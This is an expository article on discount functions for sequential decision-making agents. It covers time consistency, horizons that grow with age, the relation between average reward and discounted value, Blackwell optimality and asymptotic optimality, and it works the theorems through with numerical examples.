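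Halevy tested this by having economics students choose between $100 and a slightly different sum a week later. They chose first for payments starting immediately and then for payments starting in four weeks. Four weeks later they made the second choice again, with the $100 now available at once. In the main experiment and a repeat with a five-week gap, 176 students gave usable answers. More than half kept to their earlier choice. About a quarter of these had treated immediate and distant payments differently at the start, so the usual one-time test would have wrongly predicted that they would change their minds. About half of the students who did change their minds had shown no such difference, so the test would have missed them.

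Halevy separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Preferences are *stationary* if, at any one time, only the gap between two payments matters and not how far away they are.
- They are *time-invariant* if the person ranks payments by delay in the same way at every age.
- They are *time-consistent* if the ranking of two dated payments never changes as time passes.

Any two of time invariance, consistency and stationarity imply the third. An agent that grows more far-sighted is not time-invariant. If it is also consistent, it can't be stationary, so even when young it must treat a one-cycle delay in the distant future differently from a one-cycle delay now.

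### The condition for keeping a plan

Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 13 says exactly which schemes are consistent. A scheme is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each cycle $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

In cycle $k$, the weights the agent gives to the remaining cycles must be proportional to the weights it gave those same cycles in cycle 1.

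One half of the proof is that rescaling the weights never changes the ranking of policies, so a plan that was best in cycle 1 is still best in cycle $k$.

For the other half, suppose that the later weights are not a rescaled copy. Then there are two future cycles, $t_1$ and $t_2$, whose relative weight has changed. For example, the agent in cycle 1 might give $t_2$ half the weight of $t_1$, while the agent in cycle $k$ gives it four fifths. Now let the agent choose, in cycle $k$, between a reward of 0.65 at $t_1$ and a reward of 1 at $t_2$. In cycle 1 it plans to take the 0.65, because 0.65 is more than 0.5. In cycle $k$ it waits for the 1, because 0.65 is less than 0.8. Any reward between the two ratios would do, and Lattimore and Hutter use the midpoint. (They treat separately the case where a cycle has zero weight at one age and positive weight at another.)

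Strotz's older result follows in two lines. Let the sliding weights be $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$ for delays of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In cycle 2, the reward of cycle $t$ has the weight $w_{t-2}$, and in cycle 1 it had the weight $w_{t-1}$. By the theorem,

$$w_{t-2} = \alpha_2\, w_{t-1} \quad \text{for all } t \ge 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_j = w_0 \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_2}\right)^{j}.$$

Each weight is the same multiple of the one before, which is geometric discounting with $\gamma = 1/\alpha_2$. Strotz proved this in continuous time and illustrated it with calendar years. Under a constant discount rate, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957, so a person who divides spending between the two years in 1956 has no reason to change the division in 1957.

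Authors often quote Strotz's result without the condition that the weights slide, meaning that they depend on how far away a reward is and not on its date. Gan and colleagues, for example, call geometric discounting with a constant factor the only time-consistent discount function. But any sequence of weights is time-consistent if the agent ties each weight to a date and never changes it.

### Always next time

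An agent that violates the condition in Theorem 13 can lose everything, as does the one that looks two cycles ahead and keeps postponing its reward. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, acting for the first time in cycle $k$ earns a reward of $k/(k+1)$. In cycle 1 the agent plans to collect 2/3 in cycle 2, in cycle 2 it plans to collect 3/4 in cycle 3, and so on, so it never collects anything. In cycle 1 it gives full weight to cycle 2 and none to cycle 3, but in cycle 2 it gives full weight to both, and no rescaling turns the first pair of weights into the second. If the two-cycle window stayed fixed on cycles 1 and 2, the agent would act in cycle 2 as planned and collect 2/3.

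Game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth, which creates the same kind of sliding window. Lattimore and Hutter say serious inconsistency seems rare in practice, presumably because few strategic games reward endless postponement.

### How the horizon changes with age

Date-tied weights satisfy Theorem 13 automatically, with every $\alpha_k$ equal to 1. Hutter compares five families of them, defining the effective horizon as the number of steps that carry half of the remaining weight. The first three columns below follow his table, and the others give the horizon at three ages. The power weights $k^{-1-\varepsilon}$ use $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

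| Weights | Weight of cycle $k$ | Horizon at age $k$ | Age 10 | Age 100 | Age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, $m = 1{,}000$ | 1 up to cycle $m$, then 0 | $(m-k+1)/2$ | 496 | 451 | 1 |
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.95$ | $\gamma^k$ | $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic | $1/(k(k+1))$ | $k$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $k^{-1.5}$ | about $3k$ | 29 | 299 | 2,999 |
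| Near-harmonic | $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ | about $k^2$ | 81 | about 9,800 | about 998,000 |

An agent with a fixed lifetime becomes more short-sighted as its end approaches. All five agents are consistent, including the last, whose horizon grows much faster than its age.

The horizons differ because the tail weights shrink in different ways. With geometric weights, the remaining weight halves whenever we add a fixed number of cycles to the agent's age. With power weights, the tail weight $\Gamma_k$ is roughly $k^{-\varepsilon}/\varepsilon$, so it halves when

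$$\left(\frac{k+h}{k}\right)^{-\varepsilon} = \frac12, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad h = \left(2^{1/\varepsilon}-1\right)k.$$

With power weights, the tail halves when the age is multiplied by $2^{1/\varepsilon}$, so the horizon is proportional to age. The quadratic weights behave like power weights with $\varepsilon = 1$, so the age has to double. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ make the agent much more far-sighted, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the horizon is about 1,023 times its age. With near-harmonic weights, the tail at age $k$ is roughly $1/\ln k$, so halving it requires squaring the age.

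These agents keep their plans, whereas an agent with a rising $\gamma$ does not. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, cycle $k+1$ counts $k/(k+2)$ times as much as cycle $k$. This ratio is 0.83 at cycle 10, 0.98 at cycle 100 and 0.998 at cycle 1,000. The agent becomes more patient with age, but even in cycle 1 it uses the ratio 0.998 for a choice between cycles 1,000 and 1,001, so it still prefers the same option when it gets there. An agent with a rising $\gamma$ applies its current $\gamma$ to all later cycles, then changes its plans when those cycles arrive and its $\gamma$ is higher.

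#### Experiments the agent eventually tries

A growing horizon also helps with exploration. Consider again the agent with one arm that always pays 0.9 and another that pays 1 every time with probability 25% and otherwise nothing. At $\gamma = 0.95$ it never tries the unknown arm. Trying it costs 0.65 in expected reward in the current cycle and gains 0.025 in each later cycle. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the net gain from trying it in cycle $k$ is

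$$-\frac{0.65}{k(k+1)} + \frac{0.025}{k+1} = \frac{0.025\,k - 0.65}{k(k+1)}.$$

This is positive from cycle 27 onward and reaches its maximum in both cycle 52 and cycle 53. So the agent plans from the start to experiment around cycle 52, and it keeps to that plan. If it tries the arm in cycle 52, its total expected regret is 1.95, whereas the regret of an agent that never experiments grows forever.

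A lower chance of success only postpones the experiment. If the unknown arm is good with probability $p$, the agent loses $0.9-p$ once and gains $0.1p$ in every later cycle, so the experiment becomes worthwhile at some age for any $p$ above zero. Hutter reports more generally that, with quadratic weights, an agent that has to learn its environment and follows the best policy for doing so eventually performs as well as if it had known the environment from the start. This holds in bandit problems and in many other settings where mistakes aren't permanent.

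#### Do people plan as far ahead as they are old?

Hutter suggests that people aged $k$ years usually don't plan their lives for more than perhaps the next $k$ years, which is part of why he finds the proportional horizon appealing. Lattimore and Hutter similarly contrast children, who plan a few months or at most a few years ahead, with adults, who think about retirement. They cite a field experiment in Denmark that estimated people's discount rates.

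The comparison is plausible for the first half of life. A 20-year-old would plan mainly up to the age of 40, and a 40-year-old up to 80. But an 80-year-old would have to plan up to 160. Callender mentions the natural life cycle as a reason for a changing discount rate, since a person who will probably die within 35 years may want to take that into account. That suggests the horizon shrinks in old age, as it does with a fixed lifetime.

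Growing patience also doesn't show that people have weights tied to dates. A ten-year-old with Hutter's quadratic weights would value a reward at age 11 at 83% of the same reward at age 10, but a reward at age 61 at 97% of the same reward at age 60. A child who is equally impatient about all years would instead resemble the agent with a rising $\gamma$. Strotz suspected that most people are born with inconsistent weights and that parents and society teach them to plan consistently. Hutter's remark illustrates the formula, and he offers no data for it.

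### Small inconsistencies cost little

Computers round numbers, so even an agent with consistent weights may use slightly different ones from cycle to cycle. Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 15 limits the damage. Let $\Delta_k$ be the total difference between the weights used in cycles $k$ and $k+1$, counting only rewards still to come:

$$\Delta_k = \sum_{i=k+1}^{\infty} \left| d^k_i - d^{k+1}_i \right|.$$

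Suppose the agent does what looks best in each cycle, without realising that its weights will change. Compared with the plan it preferred in cycle 1, and using the weights of cycle 1, it loses at most

$$\varepsilon + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_{t-1},$$

where $t$ is the first cycle from which no policy can expect to collect more than $\varepsilon$. If the weights change by a total of one millionth per cycle and $t$ is 1,000, the loss is below 0.001 plus $\varepsilon$.

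To prove it, we compare the weights of successive cycles. Moving from the weights of cycle 1 to those of cycle 2 changes the difference in value between any two courses of action by at most $\Delta_1$, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent's new plan is at least as good as its old one under the new weights. The loss under the old weights is therefore at most $\Delta_1$ plus the loss under the new weights. We repeat this until cycle $t$, after which the agent can lose at most $\varepsilon$ more.

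The theorem also covers an agent that has consistent weights but looks only $N$ cycles ahead. Each time its window moves, one new cycle enters the calculation, and the bound is the total weight of cycles $N+1$ to $2N$. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ and a window of 100 cycles, that is $1/101 - 1/201$, or about 0.5% of the total weight. With equal weights and a window of two cycles, the bound is 2, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the agent that postpones forever.

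The bound cannot be much lower in general either. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that values rewards in the coming cycles but never in the current one. It keeps moving on towards slightly better rewards, and its loss can come arbitrarily close to the bound.

### Playing against later selves

An agent that knows its discount weights will change can do better than one that doesn't know. Strotz described two strategies for such an agent, in a paper that opens with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him to the mast.

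The first is precommitment, which removes the later choice. Two weeks before the $20 is due, the person with hyperbolic weights values the $50 at $8.33 and the $20 at $6.67. If this person knows that the preference will flip, they would pay up to $1.67 to lock in the $50. Strotz took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. He thought people don't do this more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will come up.

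The other strategy is to consider only plans that later selves will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent as a series of players, one per cycle, each with its own weights. In their example, the first player can take a reward of 4 and end the game. Otherwise it gets 1, and the second player chooses between 3 immediately, or 1 immediately and 3 a cycle later. The first player weights the three cycles 2, 1 and 2, so it values the three possible outcomes as follows:

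- taking the 4: $2 \times 4 = 8$
- continuing, if the second player takes the 3: $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 3 = 5$
- continuing, if the second player waits: $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 = 9$

A naive first player continues, expecting 9. But the second player gives the last two cycles weights of 3 and 1, so it values the immediate reward of 3 at 9 and waiting at only 6. It takes the 3, which leaves the first player with 5. A first player that foresees this takes the 4.

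Such a policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that after any history, no player can gain by changing only its own action, given what the later players will do. By Theorem 19, at least one exists under the same assumptions that guarantee a best policy for a single set of weights. The proof cuts off all rewards after some cycle, solves the finite game backwards from its end, and then moves the cutoff later and later. As in the proof that a best policy exists, some of these solutions converge to a policy. This limit is still an equilibrium because the contribution of rewards after the cutoff shrinks to zero.

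There may be more than one equilibrium. In the postponement environment, the agent with a two-cycle window has exactly two. In one, players in odd cycles act and players in even cycles wait, so the agent collects 1/2 in cycle 1. In the other, the roles are reversed and it collects 2/3 in cycle 2. Both are better than waiting forever, and the first player can choose the second equilibrium by waiting. But Lattimore and Hutter say that, in general, it is unclear how the players would settle on one equilibrium. They see this as another reason to use consistent weights.

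Equilibria can also be hard to compute. Gan and colleagues study agents whose $\gamma$ changes with age and prove that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so the time required grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. With a constant $\gamma$, standard methods find a best policy in polynomial time.

### What an agent's birth date decides

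Date-tied weights make the agent's choices depend on when its clock started. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, suppose an agent in cycle $k$ can have a reward of 0.9 now or 1 in the next cycle. It waits only if $k/(k+2)$ exceeds 0.9, so an agent aged 10 takes the 0.9 and one aged 100 waits, even if both have the same knowledge and options. If an engineer resets the older agent's cycle counter to 1, the agent will abandon its plan to wait.

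Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, find the same dependence in groups. Suppose two people with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.95 decide jointly, starting with equal weight. To keep its plans, the group must multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor every period. After ten periods, the less patient member has about 0.2% of the total weight. The group has become more far-sighted without abandoning any plan, but an identical pair that formed ten periods later would choose differently. Millner and Heal write that such preferences behave "as if there is a fixed origin of the time axis". If the pair reset to equal weights every period, the founding date wouldn't matter, but they would sometimes reverse their plans.

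Hutter likes power weights because they don't require us to choose a time scale, such as a lifetime $m$ or the $1/(1-\gamma)$ of geometric discounting. If we make every cycle 24 times shorter, an agent that is many cycles old still looks about as far ahead in hours as before. But we have to choose a starting date and an exponent, which determines whether the horizon is equal to the agent's age or a thousand times as long.

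An agent is most short-sighted when it is youngest. If the reward in cycle $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, the first reward carries half of the total weight. In cycle 1, the agent would therefore accept a reward of 0.01 even if this meant losing a reward of 1 in every cycle after the 200th, because all those later cycles together carry only 1/201 of the weight. The agent becomes more patient as it ages, but by then it can't undo the choice. Time consistency guarantees only that the agent sticks to its plans, and as Callender says of geometric discounters, those plans may lead to certain ruin.

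Some philosophers would reject date-tied weights. Callender traces the objection to writers such as Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, who held that position in time alone is no reason to care more or less about something. If we accept this and also want consistency, Halevy's result leaves only stationary preferences, which means discounting geometrically or not at all. Callender replies that dates often matter for good reasons, since people age and have a limited lifespan.

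For some agents, the risk of stopping is such a reason. *Time consistent portfolio strategies for a general utility function* (2026) lets discount weights depend on both the current date and the future one, because an investor's time of death is uncertain. If we read the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ as survival probabilities, the agent's risk of stopping before the next cycle is $2/(k+2)$, which falls from 17% at cycle 10 to 2% at cycle 100. A machine whose defects tend to show up early has a similar pattern of risk. An agent that has survived to cycle 100 rescales all its later survival probabilities by the same factor, as Theorem 13 requires. The clock then naturally starts on the day the machine was switched on.

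## What changes if later rewards count as much as early ones?

Even an agent that grows more patient with age gives extra weight to its first steps. To remove this advantage altogether, we can give every cycle the same weight and divide the total by the number of cycles:

$$U_m = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m}{m}.$$

If $U_m$ approaches a limit as $m$ grows, that limit is the long-run average reward. Dewanto and Gallagher trace its use to avoid infinite totals to Howard's work in 1960, two years before Blackwell used discounting for the same purpose.

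The long-run average does not depend on any finite number of early rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the first $n$ of them changes $U_m$ by at most $n/m$, which shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. An agent that earns nothing for a million cycles and 1 per cycle afterwards has a long-run average of 1, but at $\gamma = 0.95$ its discounted value in cycle 1 is about $10^{-22{,}276}$. An agent that earns 1 per cycle for 90 cycles and nothing afterwards has a long-run average of 0 and a discounted value of 0.99.

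Hutter calls it both an obvious fact and a problem that early rewards don't affect the long-run average. Suppose an agent earns nothing until it presses a button and 1 per cycle from then on. Pressing the button in cycle 1 or in cycle 1,000,000 gives the same long-run average of 1, so both policies are optimal. In the postponement example, where the agent collects only one payment, every policy has a long-run average of 0.

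### An average that never settles

The long-run average reward may not exist. Hutter gives the example of rewards that come in runs of doubling length: a single 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. The average is 1 after the first run, then 0.33, 0.71, 0.33, 0.68 and 0.33 after the next five. Each run is one cycle longer than all the earlier runs together, so the average keeps swinging between 1/3 and about 2/3.

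In a finite Markov decision process, if an agent's choices depend only on the current state, the share of time it spends in each state settles down, and so does its average reward. But an environment that depends on the whole history can produce alternating runs of high and low rewards that keep doubling in length, so that the average never settles.

### When the average and the discounted value agree

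Hutter compares $U_m$, the average of the rewards so far, with $V_k$, the discounted value of future rewards at age $k$. His main theorem is that if $U_m$ and $V_k$ both approach limits as the agent ages, the limits are equal. This holds for every stream of bounded rewards and all summable discount weights that never increase.

The theorem is about the discounted value in late cycles, so it doesn't make the value in cycle 1 a good guide to the long-run average. The agent that stops earning rewards after 90 cycles has a discounted value of 0.99 in cycle 1, although its long-run average is 0. Its discounted value equals that average only from cycle 91 onward.

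One limit can also exist without the other. The table shows where each quantity settles, or the range over which it keeps swinging.

| Rewards | Average so far | Value ahead, γ = 0.95 | Value ahead, weights 1/(k(k+1)) | Value ahead, weights 1/(k ln² k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 |

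With geometric weights, the horizon stays the same while the runs get longer. At the start of a run of 100 ones, an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ has a value of at least 0.994, and at the start of a run of 100 zeros its value is at most 0.006. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the horizon equals the agent's age. If the runs lengthen by one cycle each time, the horizon eventually covers many of them and the value settles at 1/2. But if each run is twice as long as the last, it is about as long as the agent's life so far, and the value keeps oscillating.

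The near-harmonic weights $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ give a steady value even for the doubling runs. Number the runs from 0, so that run $j$ starts in cycle $2^j$. The tail weight at cycle $k$ is roughly $1/\ln k$, which is $1/(j\ln 2)$ at the start of run $j$ and $1/((j+1)\ln 2)$ at its end. The run's share of the remaining weight is therefore about

$$1 - \frac{j}{j+1} = \frac{1}{j+1}.$$

Run 99 carries about 1% of the remaining weight, and the next run carries almost as much. The future value therefore averages over more and more runs, half of which consist of ones, and approaches 1/2. The average of past rewards never converges, because the latest run always makes up about half of the agent's past.

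Hutter's conditions use the quasi-horizon, $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$. If it is always at least some fixed fraction of the agent's age, then whenever the long-run average reward converges, the discounted value of future rewards does too. If it is always at most some fixed multiple of the age, then whenever the discounted value converges, the average does too. Power weights such as $k^{-1.5}$ meet both conditions, so one limit exists exactly when the other does. Geometric weights meet only the second condition, and near-harmonic weights meet only the first. Hutter also proves that neither condition can be weakened. For any non-increasing weights that violate one, he constructs a stream of zeros and ones for which the corresponding implication fails.

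To prove the first guarantee, Hutter rewrites the discounted sum in terms of averages. Let $\delta_j = \gamma_j - \gamma_{j+1}$ be the drop in weight after cycle $j$. Each weight is the sum of all later drops, so

$$V_k = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{j=k}^{\infty}\delta_j\,(r_k + \dots + r_j) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{j=k}^{\infty}\delta_j\,\big(jU_j - (k-1)U_{k-1}\big).$$

If all these averages lie within $\varepsilon$ of some number $\alpha$, then $V_k$ lies within $(1 + 2k\gamma_k/\Gamma_k)\,\varepsilon$ of $\alpha$. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, this bound is less than $3\varepsilon$ at every age $k$. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound is $(1+0.1k)\,\varepsilon$, so the guarantee gets weaker as the agent ages.

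### Letting the discount factor approach 1

We can also connect the two measures by keeping the agent at the start of its life and raising $\gamma$ towards 1. Dewanto and Gallagher give Blackwell's formula for a finite Markov decision process. If the first reward counts in full, a policy's discounted total is

$$\frac{g}{1-\gamma} + b + e(\gamma),$$

where $g$ is its long-run average reward and $e(\gamma)$ shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The number $b$, called the bias, is the total amount by which the policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its own long-run average.

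Legg and Hutter's explorer, which earns 0.2 for 80 cycles and 1 afterwards, has an average reward of $g = 1$ and a bias of $b = -80 \times 0.8 = -64$. An explorer that needs 800 cycles has the same average but a bias of −640. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the discounted total is higher for the faster explorer, because the terms in $g$ are equal and its bias is higher.

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every $\gamma$ above some threshold below 1. Such a policy has the highest possible average reward and, among policies with that average, the highest bias. Further terms of the formula break any remaining ties.

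Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline the proof that a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists in a finite process. For each $\gamma$, some best policy chooses its action based on the current state alone, and there are only finitely many policies of this kind. Each policy's value solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. The difference between two such values is therefore either always zero or zero at only finitely many points. The ranking of the policies doesn't change above the highest $\gamma$ below 1 at which any two values cross, so a policy that is best there stays best all the way to 1. The range of discount factors therefore splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy (*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, 2026).

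Knowing when a Blackwell-optimal policy becomes best isn't quite enough to find it. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses among three options:

- a reward of 1 immediately
- nothing at first, then 6, then −8, worth $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$
- nothing at first, then 8/3, then −16/9, worth $\frac{8}{3}\gamma - \frac{16}{9}\gamma^2$

The immediate reward is an optimal choice for every $\gamma$ from 1/2 upward. But at $\gamma = 3/4$ the option with 8/3 is also worth 1, so a program that uses this factor may return that option, although it isn't Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, which is 3/4 here. They point out that earlier papers, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, had often overlooked the difference.

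#### How close to 1 is close enough?

The threshold can be extremely close to 1, even in a small environment. Suppose an agent normally earns 0.5 per cycle and can give up one cycle's reward to buy a lottery ticket. The ticket wins if it survives three draws in a row, one per cycle, each with a 1 in 10 chance. A win raises the agent's reward to 1 per cycle forever. The ticket costs 0.5 and wins an extra 0.5 per cycle with probability 1/1,000, starting three cycles later, so it is worth buying if

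$$\frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma} > 1{,}000,$$

which requires $\gamma$ to be above about 0.9990. Each extra draw brings the threshold about ten times closer to 1. An agent that maximises its long-run average buys tickets until it wins, however many draws there are.

The lottery adapts an example from Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. They prove that in any process with $n$ states, whole-number rewards between $-W$ and $W$, and probabilities that are multiples of $1/M$, the threshold $\gamma$ satisfies

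$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4WM^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}}.$$

The lottery has four states (no ticket, two stages of the draw, and the win). We can rescale its rewards to −1, 0 and 1 without affecting any choice. With $n = 4$, $W = 1$ and $M = 10$, the right-hand side is 1/40,000, so any $\gamma$ above 0.999975 is safe for every process of this size. Grand-Clément and Petrik's 2023 formula also gives a safe factor, but it is within $10^{-84}$ of 1.

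The newer bound can't be improved by much, because the lottery shows that the factor $M^{n-1}$ is unavoidable. With 20 states and probabilities in tenths, the threshold can lie within $10^{-19}$ of 1. The running-time guarantees of many standard planning methods grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a discount factor this close to 1 is impractical for them. Linear programming is less affected, since its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write $\gamma$.

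All these bounds assume that we know the probabilities and rewards exactly. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, point out that a tiny change in the environment can make the threshold jump. For example, suppose the explorer earns $0.9+\delta$ per cycle after its first 80 cycles, while the settler still earns 0.9 throughout. The explorer is better if

$$\gamma^{80} > \frac{0.7}{0.7+\delta}.$$

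The threshold is 0.9983 for $\delta = 0.1$ and 0.99998 for $\delta = 0.001$. If $\delta$ is exactly zero, the explorer never catches up, so the settler is better for every $\gamma$ and the threshold drops to 0. No amount of noisy data can establish that $\delta$ is exactly zero.

Boone and Tuynman get around this by treating near ties as ties. After $t$ observations, their algorithm ignores differences smaller than $t^{-1/4}$ and uses the bias to choose among the policies that remain. The probability that it recommends a Blackwell-optimal policy approaches 1. But the tolerance falls to 0.001 only after a trillion observations, and the algorithm may never be able to certify its answer. They prove that an algorithm can do so in finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the standard equations for the best average and bias.

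One discount factor can also serve several known tasks. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers finitely many problems that each end after a limited number of steps. Their highest threshold is below 1, so any factor between that threshold and 1 works for all of them.

### Should endless tasks use averages?

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue that tasks without a natural end should use average reward. Their argument concerns programs that can't store a separate action for every state and must use one set of adjustable numbers for all states. Improving such a program's behaviour in one state may worsen it in another. Among the policies the program can represent, one may then have the highest discounted value from state A and another from state B, with none best from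 both.

An obvious remedy is to average the discounted values over all states, weighted by how often the policy visits them in the long run. But then the discount factor drops out. If we start the agent in a state drawn with these long-run frequencies, its expected reward is $g$ in every coming cycle, and its discounted total is

$$g + \gamma g + \gamma^2 g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-\gamma}.$$

For any $\gamma$, this ranks policies exactly as the long-run average does.

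One reply is to score each policy from a fixed starting point, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. This gives every policy a single number, and $\gamma$ matters again. But the score then depends heavily on the first few states, which an agent in an endless task may never see again.

Dewanto and Gallagher accept discounting when it is part of the problem, because of interest or a constant risk of termination, but favour average reward when the designer adds $\gamma$ for convenience. They also note that average-reward methods can be extended to account for the bias, which would distinguish a fast explorer from a slow one without a discount factor.

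Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that a small change in a policy can cause a large change in its long-run average reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 per cycle but has a small probability $p$ in each cycle of falling into a trap where it earns nothing forever. Its average is 1 if $p$ is zero and 0 for any positive $p$. By contrast, its discounted value is 0.98 at $\gamma = 0.95$ and $p = 0.001$. Such jumps in the average give little guidance to learning methods that adjust a policy in small steps.

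Most algorithms for average reward therefore assume that the agent can't get permanently stuck in different parts of the environment. One common version of this assumption is NP-hard to check, so no known method can check it efficiently in every case. Dewanto and Gallagher assume it throughout their analysis.

The trap also shows when averages are the wrong measure. If every machine eventually breaks down for good, every policy has a long-run average reward of 0, including one that doubles the machine's working life. A discount factor that represents the risk of breakdown would still distinguish these policies. The case for averages is strongest when the task continues indefinitely and mistakes can be repaired.

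### What an agent can learn in the long run

An agent that starts out ignorant has to make some mistakes, so we might ask only that it eventually does as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this goal. Both use the gap, in each cycle, between the value of the agent's policy and the highest value still available from its current history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment considered. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

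Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weaker standard in all computable environments. Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

Lattimore and Hutter show that the difficulty extends beyond AIXI. If the discount weights are computable, no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all environments that a computer program could simulate without using chance.

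The proof uses an agent with two actions, "up" and "down". In one environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. To be strongly optimal there, the agent must eventually stop choosing down many times in a row. A second environment behaves the same way at first, but from some late cycle onward, every down that follows a long enough unbroken run of downs gives a reward of 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, these rewards start with the sixth down in a row, so at the start of the run, always choosing down has a value of $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, compared with 0.5 for always choosing up. By then the agent has stopped trying such runs, so it never discovers the higher reward.

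The weaker standard lets an agent repeat such tests forever if it spaces them further and further apart. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that meets this standard under geometric discounting, but no computer could run it. For any deterministic agent that a computer can run, there is an environment that simulates the agent and gives a reward of 1 only for actions the agent won't choose. The agent then gets no reward, although it could have received 1 in every cycle.

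With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, no agent meets even the weaker standard. An agent that is a million cycles old has a horizon of a million cycles, so a test may have to last another million cycles before it yields a reward. However rarely the agent runs such tests, each one takes up about half of its life up to the end of that test. The earlier finding that a growing horizon helps an agent explore applies to bandit problems, where a single pull provides information however old the agent is. In the class of all computable environments, though, some rewards appear only after a test as long as the agent's horizon.

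Both standards also count an agent as optimal even after it walks into an inescapable trap, because it then has no better option. Lattimore and Hutter consider this unavoidable for learning agents in environments where mistakes can be permanent.

#### From discounted learning to low regret

Regret counts losses from early mistakes, because it compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of cycles, the average loss per cycle shrinks to zero.

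*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, proves that an agent that learns to maximise discounted value can also achieve such sublinear regret. Their agent picks a possible environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon before picking again. In the two-armed bandit from earlier, the agent believes that the unknown arm is good with probability 25%, so it soon picks an environment in which that arm is good and tries the arm. The gap between the agent's value and the best available value shrinks to zero on average over the possible histories.

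This implies sublinear regret under two further conditions:

- The weights are positive and never increase, and the horizon, for any fixed share of the remaining weight, grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric weights qualify, but $1/(k(k+1))$ does not.
- The environment is recoverable. Whatever policy the agent has followed so far, the best value it can expect from then on approaches the value it would have had by following the best policy all along.

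Without recoverability, an early mistake could reduce the agent's reward in every later cycle. Researchers who study regret in finite Markov decision processes often assume that the agent can reach every state from every other, as *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does.

The horizon condition connects discounted value to undiscounted total reward. If the horizon is short compared with the agent's age, we can divide the agent's life into many stretches of about one horizon each. Small losses in discounted value within these stretches then add up to a small loss in average reward.

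Geometric discounting alone therefore doesn't prevent learning. Unlike a Bayes-optimal agent, the agent that picks environments at random experiments even when doing so lowers its discounted value.

### No score can have everything

Discounted value and average reward each lack something we might want. Discounting treats early and late dates differently, while the long-run average doesn't register a single improvement. The economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score for endless streams can avoid both faults. It can't satisfy these two requirements together:

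- Swapping the rewards of two dates never changes the score.
- Raising some rewards without lowering any always raises the score.

The proof needs only rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose a score meets both requirements. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed in some order, $q_1, q_2, q_3, \dots$, one for each cycle. Each real number $x$ between 0 and 1 then defines a stream that pays 1 in cycle $k$ if $q_k < x$ and 0 otherwise. Raising one of the stream's zeros to 1 must raise its score, which leaves a gap between the old score and the new one.

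The stream for a larger number $y$ pays 1 wherever the stream for $x$ does, and also in infinitely many other cycles. We can move the added 1 in the improved stream for $x$ into one of those cycles by swapping dates, which doesn't change the stream's score. The stream for $y$ still pays 1 at additional dates, so it scores higher than the improved stream for $x$. The gap for $y$ therefore lies entirely above the gap for $x$.

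Each real number between 0 and 1 would then have its own separate gap. Each gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps contain the same one. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such score exists.

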